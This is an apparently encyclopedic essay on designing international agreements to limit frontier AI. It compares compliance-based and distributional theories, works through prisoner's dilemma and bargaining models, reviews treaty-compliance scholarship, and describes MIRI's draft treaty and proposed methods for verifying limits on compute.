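# Compliance and distribution in the design of international agreements on frontier AI

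## International limits on frontier AI and the two theories of how to design them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time, and also their development. A small number of companies in the United States, China and Europe do most of this development, and since about 2023 researchers and campaigners have proposed several international agreements to limit or regulate it. The two main theories of how to design such an agreement differ over what would most likely make it fail. In one, the main risk is that governments sign and then build in secret. In the other, it is that the terms would burden some states and companies far more than others, so the losers would refuse to sign or later pull out.

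Most proposals for an international agreement on frontier AI start from compute, the computing power used to train a system, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed recent proposals and found that most set a threshold of training compute and impose duties on whoever exceeds it, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and security rules. A compute cap goes further and forbids training above the limit. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that even a cap would not stop progress altogether, since better data and algorithms would still improve the systems below it. Some drafts, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would also restrict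 research. Governments might also promise to warn each other of serious incidents. The United States and China have discussed a mechanism for this, but it was not yet operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Advocates want such rules because they fear that people will use advanced AI to make weapons or mount cyber attacks, or that humans will lose control of the systems. They prefer an international agreement to domestic law because the harm would cross borders, the chip supply chain is global, and competing states may neglect safety.

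As of December 2026, no treaty that limits frontier AI is in force. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a binding treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, needs five ratifications to enter into force, according to the legal blog network LexBlog. In late October, the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed only one, by the European Union.

### Terms, joining and keeping

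Governments that want an agreement must first settle where a cap lies, whose laboratories it binds, how long it lasts, and who bears the cost. Enough of them must then join. Finally, the members must keep the rules, possibly for years, while the technology keeps changing.

Twenty states and the EU have signed the Council of Europe convention, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but ratification has stalled. The Hungarian news site Portfolio, in *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), explains that a signature brings a government some credit at once, whereas ratification may require a vote in parliament, legal review and new domestic rules. Ratification has stalled even though the convention requires rather little of AI companies, much less than a compute cap would. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the convention's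 exemptions for most private-sector activity to limit its effect.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a game-theoretic study of a pause by two rival countries, tests separately whether each country would join an agreement and whether it would comply. A country will join only if it expects to do better inside the agreement than in a race. Once inside, it will comply only if it expects to do better by pausing honestly than by advancing in secret. The two decisions affect each other because governments look ahead. If the only inspections that would deter cheating would burden a country more than the pause would benefit it, even a government that intended to comply would decline to join.

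Agreements among more than two states also face free-riding, in which a state benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself. A member can free-ride by cheating, and an outsider can do it openly. Finke describes a hypothetical agreement between China and the members of NATO. A state outside the agreement, previously far behind, acquires enough chips to train a system at the agreed limit. It has gained from the members' caution and is now roughly level with them. Finke expects members to press other states to sign, though for a different reason: the gravest risks of AI development fall on all of humanity, including countries that do none of it.

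### Two games

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. In the table below, the leading state (the one ahead in frontier AI) chooses a row and the trailing state chooses a column. Each cell shows the outcome's value to the leading state first and to the trailing state second. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

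| | Trailing state holds back | Trailing state races |
|---|---|---|
| Leading state holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Leading state races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the trailing state holds back, the leading state gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If the trailing state races, the leading state gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. The leading state does better by racing in both cases, and the same is true of the trailing state. So both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by both holding back.

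*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of controls built into AI chips, describes two racing states in much this position. An uncoordinated race carries a significant risk of disaster for both, through misuse, a great-power war or loss of control of the systems, so racing together ranks below holding back together in the table. But a state that abandons an agreement first may improve its chance of winning the race, which is why that outcome scores a 4. The table depends on states ranking this outcome highest. A government that thought a lone winner would probably lose control of its own system might rank joint restraint highest instead, and would then have no wish to cheat on a partner it trusted.

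Verification, the procedures and tools by which one party can check that another is keeping the rules, lowers the expected payoff from cheating. Suppose a state that cheats gets 4 if the other doesn't notice in time, but if the other does notice, it goes back to racing and both get 2. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating is worth 4 − 2*p* on average. Honest restraint is worth 3, so cheating is the worse choice once *p* rises above one half. A sanction on top of the lost agreement would lower that threshold. However, monitoring is itself a burden. In Gan's model, cooperation fails if deterring secret work takes so much monitoring that either country would lose more from it than the pause is worth.

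Even if neither state is tempted to cheat, the two can still disagree over terms. In this case both want an agreement but must choose between two drafts. Under the Freeze draft, both stop where they are, so the leading state keeps its lead. Finke puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. Under the Catch-up draft, the leading state stops at once and the trailing state may continue until it has drawn level. If the two insist on different drafts, they get no agreement and the race continues.

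| | Trailing state insists on Catch-up | Trailing state accepts Freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Leading state insists on Freeze | 2, 2 | 4, 3 |
| Leading state accepts Catch-up | 3, 4 | 2, 2 |

(In the bottom right-hand cell, each has given way to the other, so they still have no common text.) Game theorists call this game the battle of the sexes. Once both governments have settled on Freeze, neither gains by going back on it, because the leading state would fall from 4 to 2 and the trailing state from 3 to 2. Inspectors would therefore have no violations to find. The problem arises earlier, while each side holds out for the draft it prefers in the hope that the other will yield. If neither ever yields, they race, and both do worse than they would have under either draft. Each then receives its race payoff of 2, which is what it expects to get without an agreement, and a government has no reason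 to sign for less.

Freeze and Catch-up both lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of possible agreements in which no party can be made better off without making another worse off. Moving from one draft to the other gains one state a point and loses the other a point. A third draft might add to Freeze a rule that the leading state must scrap some of its chips, which lowers the agreement's value to that state by a point and gives the trailing state no direct benefit. This draft is worth 3 to each state and lies inside the frontier, because dropping the chip rule would help the leading state without hurting the trailing one.

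Yet a trailing state might still want the chips scrapped. Governments that may one day fight each other have reason to watch relative gains, meaning what each gains compared with its rival. Measured against the race payoff of 2, Freeze brings the leading state a gain of 2 and the trailing state a gain of 1. If each government subtracts some fraction *w* of its rival's gain from its own, the trailing state values Freeze at 1 − 2*w* and refuses it when *w* is more than one half. The leading state refuses Catch-up by the same arithmetic. The draft with the scrapped chips is worth 1 − *w* to each side, which is positive for any *w* below 1. When *w* is between one half and 1 for both governments, the wasteful draft is therefore the only one of the three that both would sign.

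The two governments may be able to avoid this with a side payment, which is money, technology or another concession given to a party so that it accepts terms it would otherwise refuse. If the leading state signs Freeze and hands over something that both governments value at half a point, each ends with 3.5, a gain of 1.5 over racing. Both then do better than under the draft with the scrapped chips. This assumes that the receiver gains as much from the payment as the giver loses, and that the receiver believes it will arrive. The leading state might lose much more than half a point by handing over technology that would help the trailing state catch up.

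### Where the theories part

Any real pause would have elements of both games. Freeze is worth 4 and 3 only if both states actually stop, and they can have good reasons not to. The theories differ on which difficulty, compliance or distribution, is likely to decide the outcome.

Compliance-based theory holds that an agreement's success depends mainly on whether the parties keep its rules. On this view, states share enough interest in avoiding a disaster to want restraint, and the main obstacle is that none can rely on the others. Proponents therefore argue that designers should build the treaty around verification, enforcement and help for states that struggle to comply.

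Distributional theory holds that whether an agreement succeeds depends mainly on who gains and who loses from its terms, among states or within them. A government will block or weaken an agreement it could have complied with if the terms hurt it or its powerful companies. Designers should therefore look first for terms that the likely losers can accept, with side payments if necessary.

In practice, the two theories differ over what negotiators should work on first, as the choice of a compute threshold shows. Proposals measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. The international thresholds that Scholefield and colleagues collected run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. A compliance theorist would ask how small a training run inspectors could find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) takes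 this approach, examining at what threshold each method of control stops working. It warns that more actors will be able to break an agreement if dangerous capabilities come to need less compute. A distributional theorist would ask whose training runs exceed each threshold. A low threshold would cover many developers in many countries, while a high one would affect the few companies with the largest training runs and the states that host them.

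These two labels organize a scattered literature in which many authors use neither. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) deals with detecting covert violations and leaves benefit sharing and enforcement to others, but this choice of subject doesn't imply a commitment to either theory. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) come near the distinction in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, an interdisciplinary research agenda, but divide the field differently. They place relative gains, distributive concerns and powerful states' efforts to shape rules in their favour under theories of power, and missing information and the difficulty of making binding commitments under theories of shared interest. But they also want those who study shared interests to examine how interests are distributed among states, so their shared-interest category covers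 both compliance and distribution. When they wrote, nobody had yet systematically assessed how that distribution explains the arrangements that governments were setting up.

A person can hold both theories, at least in moderate form. In *International AI Governance*, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says rivalry limits cooperation partly because of fear of unfair outcomes, and it lists both verification and benefit sharing among its current topics. Gan's model also accommodates both theories, since it requires that both countries want to join and that neither gain by cheating. But it takes their payoffs as given, and the pause it examines preserves each country's share of strategic control. That pause is close to the Freeze draft. Before anyone designed inspections, a distributional theorist would want to know why the trailing state had agreed to it.

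## The case for building an agreement around compliance

Political scientists and international lawyers developed much of the theory of compliance in the 1990s by studying treaties on weapons, trade and pollution. They split into two schools over why governments break their promises. The managerial school attributes violations to limited capacity and unclear terms, which members can solve through help and consultation. The enforcement school holds that demanding agreements need punishment large enough to remove the gain from cheating.

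### Violations without bad faith

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On compliance*, assume that states tend to keep their treaties. They doubt that anyone could measure this, because a tally would have to weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They think the rival assumption, that states keep their word only when it serves their interests, is equally impossible to prove. They prefer their own because it is more useful to the people who draft and run treaties. Someone who starts from the rival assumption will think mainly about sanctions, which are costly, hard to organize and of doubtful effect.

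Chayes and Chayes give three reasons to find the assumption plausible. Officials have little time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every obligation, so they follow the rule by default. Governments also spend years negotiating a treaty, which gives them a chance to fit it to their interests. And they recognize some duty to obey the law. Chayes and Chayes expect that if the Soviet Union had built a defence against ballistic missiles when no treaty forbade it, the United States would have responded with some limited countermeasure. Building the same system in breach of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty would have put cooperation between the two countries at risk for a long time.

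Violations still happen, but in their view few are deliberate. Many arise from vague wording. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to be on the periphery of the national territory, and the Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, where it was debatable whether they met the requirement.

Some governments lack the means to comply. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, requires its members to report their consumption of chemicals called CFCs. Four years later, only about half had fully done so. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the figures without technical help. Rich states can also struggle when a treaty concerns private conduct. A promise to cut sulphur dioxide binds the government, but the gas comes from power stations and cars. The necessary laws, regulators and equipment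 take years to put in place, so a government that appears to be in breach one year may be on course to comply.

To address these causes, the school proposes procedures for settling disputes over vague wording, and money and expertise for governments with weak capacity. It also expects transparency, which lets governments see what the others are doing, to restrain even a government tempted to cheat. Other members ask a suspected violator to explain itself and examine each excuse. If none holds up, the government must either conform or openly defy the rule, and Chayes and Chayes think even powerful states find this uncomfortable.

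Their example is a radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Soviet officials said it tracked objects in space. After years of argument, they admitted that the radar breached the ABM Treaty and agreed to remove it. The United States stayed in the treaty throughout. But American officials had also tied progress on future arms agreements to the radar, which an enforcement theorist would count as a threat of punishment.

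The managerial school also has a well-known case from shipping. Oil tankers used to fill their empty cargo tanks with seawater as ballast, then pump it out along with the leftover oil before reaching port. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, describes two sets of rules against this practice. One limits the discharge, for instance to 1/15,000 of a ship's cargo capacity on any voyage in ballast. The other requires newer tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which cost about $5 million per ship and gave the owner no economic benefit.

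Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, found far higher compliance with the equipment rule than with the discharge limits, even though the equipment rule was more expensive and owners had strong economic reasons to break both. Inspectors in any port can see whether a ship has the tanks, but few people see what a captain pumps out at sea.

### Easy treaties and hard ones

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states generally comply and that enforcement has played little part in most treaties, but they reject the lesson the managerial school draws from this. They quote Oran Young, a prominent member of that school, who concluded that arrangements built on enforcement "are not of much use in international society".

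They ask the reader to imagine a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed school music. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras in both districts make about the same small number of mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music, from Mahler to Haydn. Unless she allows for the difficulty of the pieces, she can't judge the effect of the cuts by counting mistakes.

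States choose which treaties to join, and a government will rarely spend years negotiating rules that it expects members to break all the time. High compliance without punishment might mean that states would keep any agreement they signed, but it might equally mean that they sign only agreements that are easy to keep. In the second case, the record is weak evidence of how they would treat agreements that are hard to keep.

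To separate these possibilities, Downs and colleagues look at the depth of cooperation, which is how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They estimate what states would have done from the situation when governments signed, or from the trend before then. By this standard, many famous agreements are shallow. The first American-Soviet agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. The second, in 1979, allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. A state gains little by cheating on an agreement that requires roughly what it had already planned to do.

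### How much punishment a tariff treaty needs

Downs and colleagues use a model of trade to show why deeper agreements need more enforcement. Two states each charge a tariff of 100 percent, and a treaty would cut both tariffs by the same proportion. Each state would like to keep its own tariff high while the other cuts, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If one cheats, the other stops cooperating for a fixed number of periods, and both tariffs go back up. The model uses a discount factor of 0.95, so a benefit one period away is worth 95 percent of the same benefit today.

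Let *B* be what the treaty is worth to a state in one period, compared with having no treaty, and let *G* be the extra amount it can gain by cheating for one period. A cheater gets *G* at once and then loses *B* in every period of punishment. If the punishment lasts *n* periods, the treaty holds as long as

*G* ≤ *B* × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ).

The bracket equals 0.95 for one period of punishment, about 1.85 for two, and 19 if the punishment never ends.

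A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent needs two periods of punishment to deter cheating, because the gain from cheating, *G*, is more than 0.95 times the treaty's benefit per period, *B*, but no more than 1.85 times. Near the starting tariff, the formula for each state's welfare makes *G* grow with the square of the cut and *B* grow roughly in proportion to it, so deeper cuts raise the gain from cheating faster than the benefit. When the cut reaches 37.19 percent, *G* is 19 times *B* and only endless punishment will deter cheating. Both states would gain from still lower tariffs, but they cannot sustain a deeper cut because neither can threaten the other with anything worse than losing the treaty for good.

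The figure of 37.19 percent comes from invented payoffs, so it is not useful as a forecast. The general pattern holds whether the punishment is a fine, a trade sanction or the end of cooperation on some other matter. The violator must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained from the violation, but the punishment doesn't have to match the offence or compensate the victim.

This reasoning applies only where states are tempted to cheat, and they are not tempted in a game like the choice between the Freeze and Catch-up drafts. Downs and colleagues concede that their argument "fizzles" if such games are much more common among important treaties than prisoner's dilemmas. Because nobody can observe governments' payoffs directly, Downs and colleagues look at cases in which governments broke the rules.

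### Cheating on purpose

The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships, was perhaps the most ambitious arms agreement of its time, but it was also among the most frequently broken. It let navies convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the American *Lexington* and *Saratoga* each came to nearly 36,000. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 percent larger than Japan had announced. Neither ambiguity nor a lack of capacity explains overweight ships, although some of the treaty's terms, such as "naval base", were vague. The United States failed to detect most of the Japanese violations. When officials did know of or suspect violations, domestic politics discouraged them from responding, so better monitoring alone might have achieved little.

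The record is longer in trade, where governments repeatedly broke the rules of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) to protect farmers and manufacturers at home. A country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling against it. Downs and colleagues trace most of these violations to the political rewards of protection. Between 1974 and 1994, the United States threatened or imposed retaliation in half of the cases it took to the GATT. When governments agreed on much deeper trade commitments and created the World Trade Organization in 1995, they also changed the rules so that retaliation goes ahead unless every member objects. Downs and colleagues see this change as consistent with their theory, since members would not have accepted the deeper commitments without more protection against being exploited.

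Some environmental agreements with weak enforcement also failed. Eleven international fisheries commissions issued catch limits that many fleets ignored. Monitoring catches is expensive, which fits the managerial account, but the main offenders included rich states that could have afforded it. They saw little point in restraining their own fishermen while others kept fishing.

In the tanker case, ports could bar or detain a ship that lacked the required equipment certificate, and one day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than the typical fine for an illegal discharge. Mitchell's comparison is good evidence that the design of a rule affects compliance, but it doesn't favour either school, because the equipment rule made violations easier to detect and more expensive.

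### Fifty environmental agreements

Because individual cases can be chosen to suit an argument, *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs, 1998) reports a broader test. Downs and two colleagues read the texts of 50 multilateral environmental agreements that were in force and had been signed by the United States. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or mentioned only non-binding arbitration, five were too ambiguous to classify, and ten referred explicitly to sanctions, fines or domestic enforcement.

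The researchers scored every agreement for depth of cooperation and strength of enforcement. Deeper agreements tended to have stronger enforcement, with a strong correlation of 0.74 between the two scores, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Downs calls the measure of depth crude. One weakness is that the researchers scored depth by how much behaviour had changed since governments signed, although a new technology or a recession could have caused the change. Enforcement that works would also raise the depth score, because it makes governments do more. The correlation therefore cannot show whether governments attach punishments to agreements they intend to be demanding, or whether agreements with punishments end up changing behaviour more. Nor can it show that a deep agreement would fail without enforcement. That would require comparing many equally deep agreements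 with and without enforcement, and Downs doubts that enough unenforced ones exist.

He also concedes much to the managerial school. He writes that most agreements need little enforcement, and that joint problem-solving is often the best way to deal with the difficulties that arise. He disagrees about the demanding minority, where he suspects that some of the causes the managerial school cites are less innocent than they look. Negotiators may leave a clause vague because they could not agree on it, in which case more talks will do little to clarify it. A government may lack inspectors because it chose not to fund them. If other countries respond by sending money, they may teach the rest that falling behind is rewarded.

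### Starting shallow

The managerial school can answer the charge that it studies easy treaties with a point Chayes and Chayes made three years before the critique: a shallow treaty can be the first step towards a deep one. The Vienna Convention of 1985 asked governments only to cooperate on research and policy concerning the ozone layer. Two years later the Montreal Protocol required them to halve their consumption of CFCs by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to end it altogether by the same date. If negotiators had insisted on strict limits from the start, essential countries might have refused to take part. Chayes and Chayes also offer good compliance as a working assumption, not a statistic, so the orchestra story damages their argument less than it damages arguments that rely on compliance rates.

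Downs replies that talking probably did not make the ozone agreements deeper. American chemical companies had developed substitutes for CFCs, which gave them a reason to lobby for a ban. He also compared two groups of agreements within the sample of 50. Fourteen began with broad membership, soft obligations and no coercive enforcement, while seven began with fewer members and much stronger enforcement, and admitted others later. The typical agreement in the first group achieved significantly less cooperation, and nearly a third of that group appeared to have achieved nothing. The seven stricter agreements increased their membership by an average of 308 percent. Seven is a small number, and Downs does not claim that starting small and strict always works, but the comparison is evidence against the idea that strong enforcement necessarily drives other states away.

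### Two arms-control treaties

Environmental agreements can survive a fair amount of cheating. Arms control is a closer parallel to frontier AI, because one state's secret violation might put another in danger.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it had no provision for inspections. A member that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly expanded its weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

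Unclear wording and weak capacity cannot explain a large secret weapons programme, so the Soviet case shows that serious violations are not always accidental. It is weaker evidence that punishment is essential, because the convention also lacked the transparency that the managerial school recommends. The convention also illustrates the selection problem. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, so the agreement was shallow for the United States, and American compliance is weak evidence of the convention's effect. The agreement was deep for the Soviet Union because it prohibited a programme that the Soviet government wanted to keep.

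The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was deep for both sides. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They exchanged data on where the missiles were, and inspectors from each side visited the other's bases, watched the destruction and monitored a missile plant around the clock. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American.

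The managerial school can point out that the 1987 treaty contained no schedule of penalties. Downs and colleagues admit that the treaty is a hard case for them, as are the later cuts in conventional forces and strategic weapons. They answer that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so the old rate of arms production is a poor guide to what Moscow would have done without the agreements. This is more convincing for the treaties of the early 1990s than for the 1987 treaty, which Mikhail Gorbachev signed when the Soviet Union was still intact. A better answer may be that each side could punish the other without written penalties, by keeping or rebuilding its own missiles if the other kept its missiles. Dai, who also studies treaty compliance, credits Downs and colleagues with showing that the expectation of such punishment helped to sustain some American-Soviet agreements that had no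 formal enforcement.

The inspections gave each government evidence that the other was disarming, but they don't explain why both wanted to disarm. They ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

### Terms taken as settled

The United States and the Soviet Union took six years to agree on the terms of the INF Treaty. In 1981 the United States offered to cancel missiles that it had not yet deployed if the Soviet Union would scrap those it already had. Soviet negotiators refused, and wanted British and French missiles to count as well. They walked out in 1983, when the first American missiles arrived in Europe. The final treaty left both sides with none, but the Soviet Union had to destroy more than twice as many as the United States, and no inspection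 scheme could have settled whether that was an acceptable bargain.

Both schools offer little on this stage because they study what happens after governments have found terms that all of them accept. Chayes and Chayes describe negotiation at length, but mostly to explain why the resulting agreement suits the signatories well enough for them to keep it. They add that where violations are widespread, the original bargain probably failed to reflect the interests of those living under it, which is close to what a distributional theorist would say. Downs notes that states may prefer different rules for distributional reasons, but sets the matter aside because whichever rule they choose will be stable. The political scientist James Fearon has since argued that strong enforcement can itself make terms harder to agree on, because states bargain longer over a deal that will bind them. In the tariff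 model, both states start with the same tariff and cut it by the same percentage, so neither is ahead and they can bargain only over the size of the cut.

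## How compliance-based proposals for frontier AI would work

The most detailed draft treaty on frontier AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think AI companies are on course to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which they published in November 2025, would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while still allowing people to use existing systems.

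The draft starts with the United States and China and is meant to bring in nearly every other country. MIRI's team estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the two countries paused, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

### Three thresholds and sixteen chips

Members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the government concerned would report the code and data in advance to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that administers the agreement. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only methods on an approved list. Anyone could train freely below 10²² FLOP. Members would also limit further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had trained between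 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP and had released many of them for anyone to download.

The main limit is deliberately low, below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025. MIRI's team would prefer to restrict what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict a system's capabilities before training it, so the team uses compute as a proxy and leaves a margin for error.

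Inspectors can enforce such limits only if they know where the chips are. The draft would require anyone with more computing capacity than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. This limit follows from the training thresholds. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so a cluster just under the limit would be little use for a banned run.

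Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The draft gives members 120 days to find and gather every cluster above the limit, but its appendix allows two years to track down those with 16 to 100 H100s. The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic, although most of the world's AI chips are in a few large facilities that inspectors could reach within days.

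The agency would also track new chips from the factory onwards. MIRI's team considers this feasible because the industry is concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines TSMC needs. Once chips are installed, inspectors would check that their owners use them to run existing models and not to train large new ones. If inspectors could not tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

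### Limits on research

A compute cap gets weaker as methods improve. MIRI's team cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, five years after signing, a developer could match a 10²⁴ FLOP run with about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the monitoring threshold.

The draft therefore also restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose systems, training across scattered sites, and improving AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, remains legal. To check compliance, inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organizations. MIRI's team puts the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000, few enough to monitor. They expect intelligence agencies to notice large research projects but are less confident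 about small ones.

### Inspections, vetoes and air strikes

A member that suspected another of cheating would first ask for an explanation, which the other would have to provide within five days. This step would fit the managerial school's approach. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the member could request a challenge inspection of the suspected site, which the host would have to open within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

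However, an Executive Council has to approve every challenge inspection by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China. As the text stands, either country could block inspections of its own sites and stop the Council from calling for sanctions against it. The Soviet Union's veto gave it similar protection under the Biological Weapons Convention.

The draft compensates for this in two ways. Both governments would run their own verification through their intelligence services, and the agency would pass them everything it collected. A member with credible evidence of a dangerous project could also take "Protective Actions" without the Council's prior consent. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips, and military strikes on AI facilities. They are meant as a last resort after measures such as sanctions have failed, though a member could skip those measures in an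 emergency. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review the action.

This punishment is on the scale that the enforcement school asks for, but it is less clear whether anyone would believe the threat. The MIRI draft's precedents for forcible action are sabotage and air strikes against Iran and Iraq, neither of which had nuclear weapons. An American strike on a Chinese data centre, or a Chinese strike on an American one, might start a war between two nuclear-armed states. The threat is therefore most credible against smaller countries, although the agreement depends most on the United States and China.

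A member could withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. Before leaving, it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It could still face Protective Actions after it left. MIRI's team found no earlier treaty that requires this much of a departing member.

They acknowledge that the political will to adopt the draft does not exist and that it is hard to predict how well it would hold up against a secret state project. They believe it would have been technically sufficient in 2025 but might not be if AI came to need much less compute. The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, they doubted that existing systems could do much to advance AI research by themselves. If that judgement no longer holds, then by their reasoning an agreement would need to control how people use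 existing models, which they expect to be more invasive.

### What each side gets from the MIRI draft

The Council's members would agree among themselves how to split the agency's funding, so at first the United States and China would pay for all of it. The commentary suggests that governments might buy chips from their owners or subsidize electricity for those who move them. The US Constitution would require the government to compensate owners for any chips it seized. The draft gives much less detail about AI companies whose value depends on future models, though it acknowledges costs to industry and financial markets.

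MIRI argues that the two powers would sign out of fear, because leaders who understood that there was even a 10 percent chance of extinction would want to stop. Other countries would join for security and for access to chips, which members could sell to outsiders only with special permission. If these incentives were not enough, the coalition could apply sanctions.

MIRI's team says the agreement would cede the American lead in AI, but some of its articles would preserve part of that lead. Companies could keep running models they had already trained above the cap, and nobody could train a new rival. A country without its own frontier model would therefore have to use someone else's, although China and others could still use models that developers have released openly. China would gain easier access to chips, because the draft presumes approval for sales between members, whereas the United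 States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. But every transfer of chip-making equipment would need the consent of both Council members, so the United States could still prevent China from importing the machines it needs to make its own chips. The draft treats access to chips as a reason to join, but Chinese negotiators would have to decide whether that access justified continued dependence.

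### What inspectors could detect

The MIRI draft lists possible ways to monitor chips and leaves the choice to the agency. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest guide to what each method can detect. It is a working paper, mostly by researchers at the American research organization RAND, and draws on the literature and 18 expert interviews. The paper divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors need to confirm that a state's declarations are true, including its claims about how it trained a model and how the model performed in safety tests. They also need to confirm that the state has left nothing out, whether at a known data centre or a hidden one.

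Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. They argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, so inspectors could still check compliance if one layer failed.

| Layer | What it would detect | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Work that differs from what the operator declared, from records the chips keep | Severe security problems unsolved; some chips may need replacing |
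| Devices that read the data passing between chips | Mismatches between that data and the declared work | Some versions could fit existing chips, but engineers have yet to develop and test them |
| Sensors such as power meters, with re-runs of sample work | Computing that the declarations don't account for | Could fit existing chips; needs new sensors and computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that an insider knows of and reports | Ready to set up; effectiveness uncertain |
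| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies in what staff say about any kind of violation | Simple and familiar from other fields; effectiveness uncertain |
| National intelligence | Any kind of violation, including hidden data centres | Available now, even to a state acting alone; hard for third parties to check |

The three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance almost immediately. Until researchers make substantial progress on the three technical layers, a determined state could probably defeat them. The scheme also covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months. MIRI's limit is far lower, at 16 H100s, so its inspectors would face a harder search than these layers are meant for.

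*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reaches a similar view of readiness but starts from three tasks: locating chips, showing that known chips are not taking part in a large training run, and confirming that a safety test is run on the right model. Inspectors could begin the first task immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras. Chips that report their own location would make those visits unnecessary, but they first need better protection against tampering.

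Showing that no large training run is under way is harder. One promising option is to limit the data flowing in and out of a group of chips. The chips could still answer users' questions, which takes little outside data, but could not efficiently join others in training a large model. Another is to attach to each chip a secure processor that compares the chip's activity with the declared work. Engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Most of the other methods need years of research.

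Physical access can often substitute for verification technology that isn't ready. An agreement signed soon would therefore need more foreign inspectors inside data centres than one signed later. This would be a greater burden for the companies with the most advanced models, and the states that host them, because they have the most secrets to lose. Both reports discuss at length how to protect such secrets.

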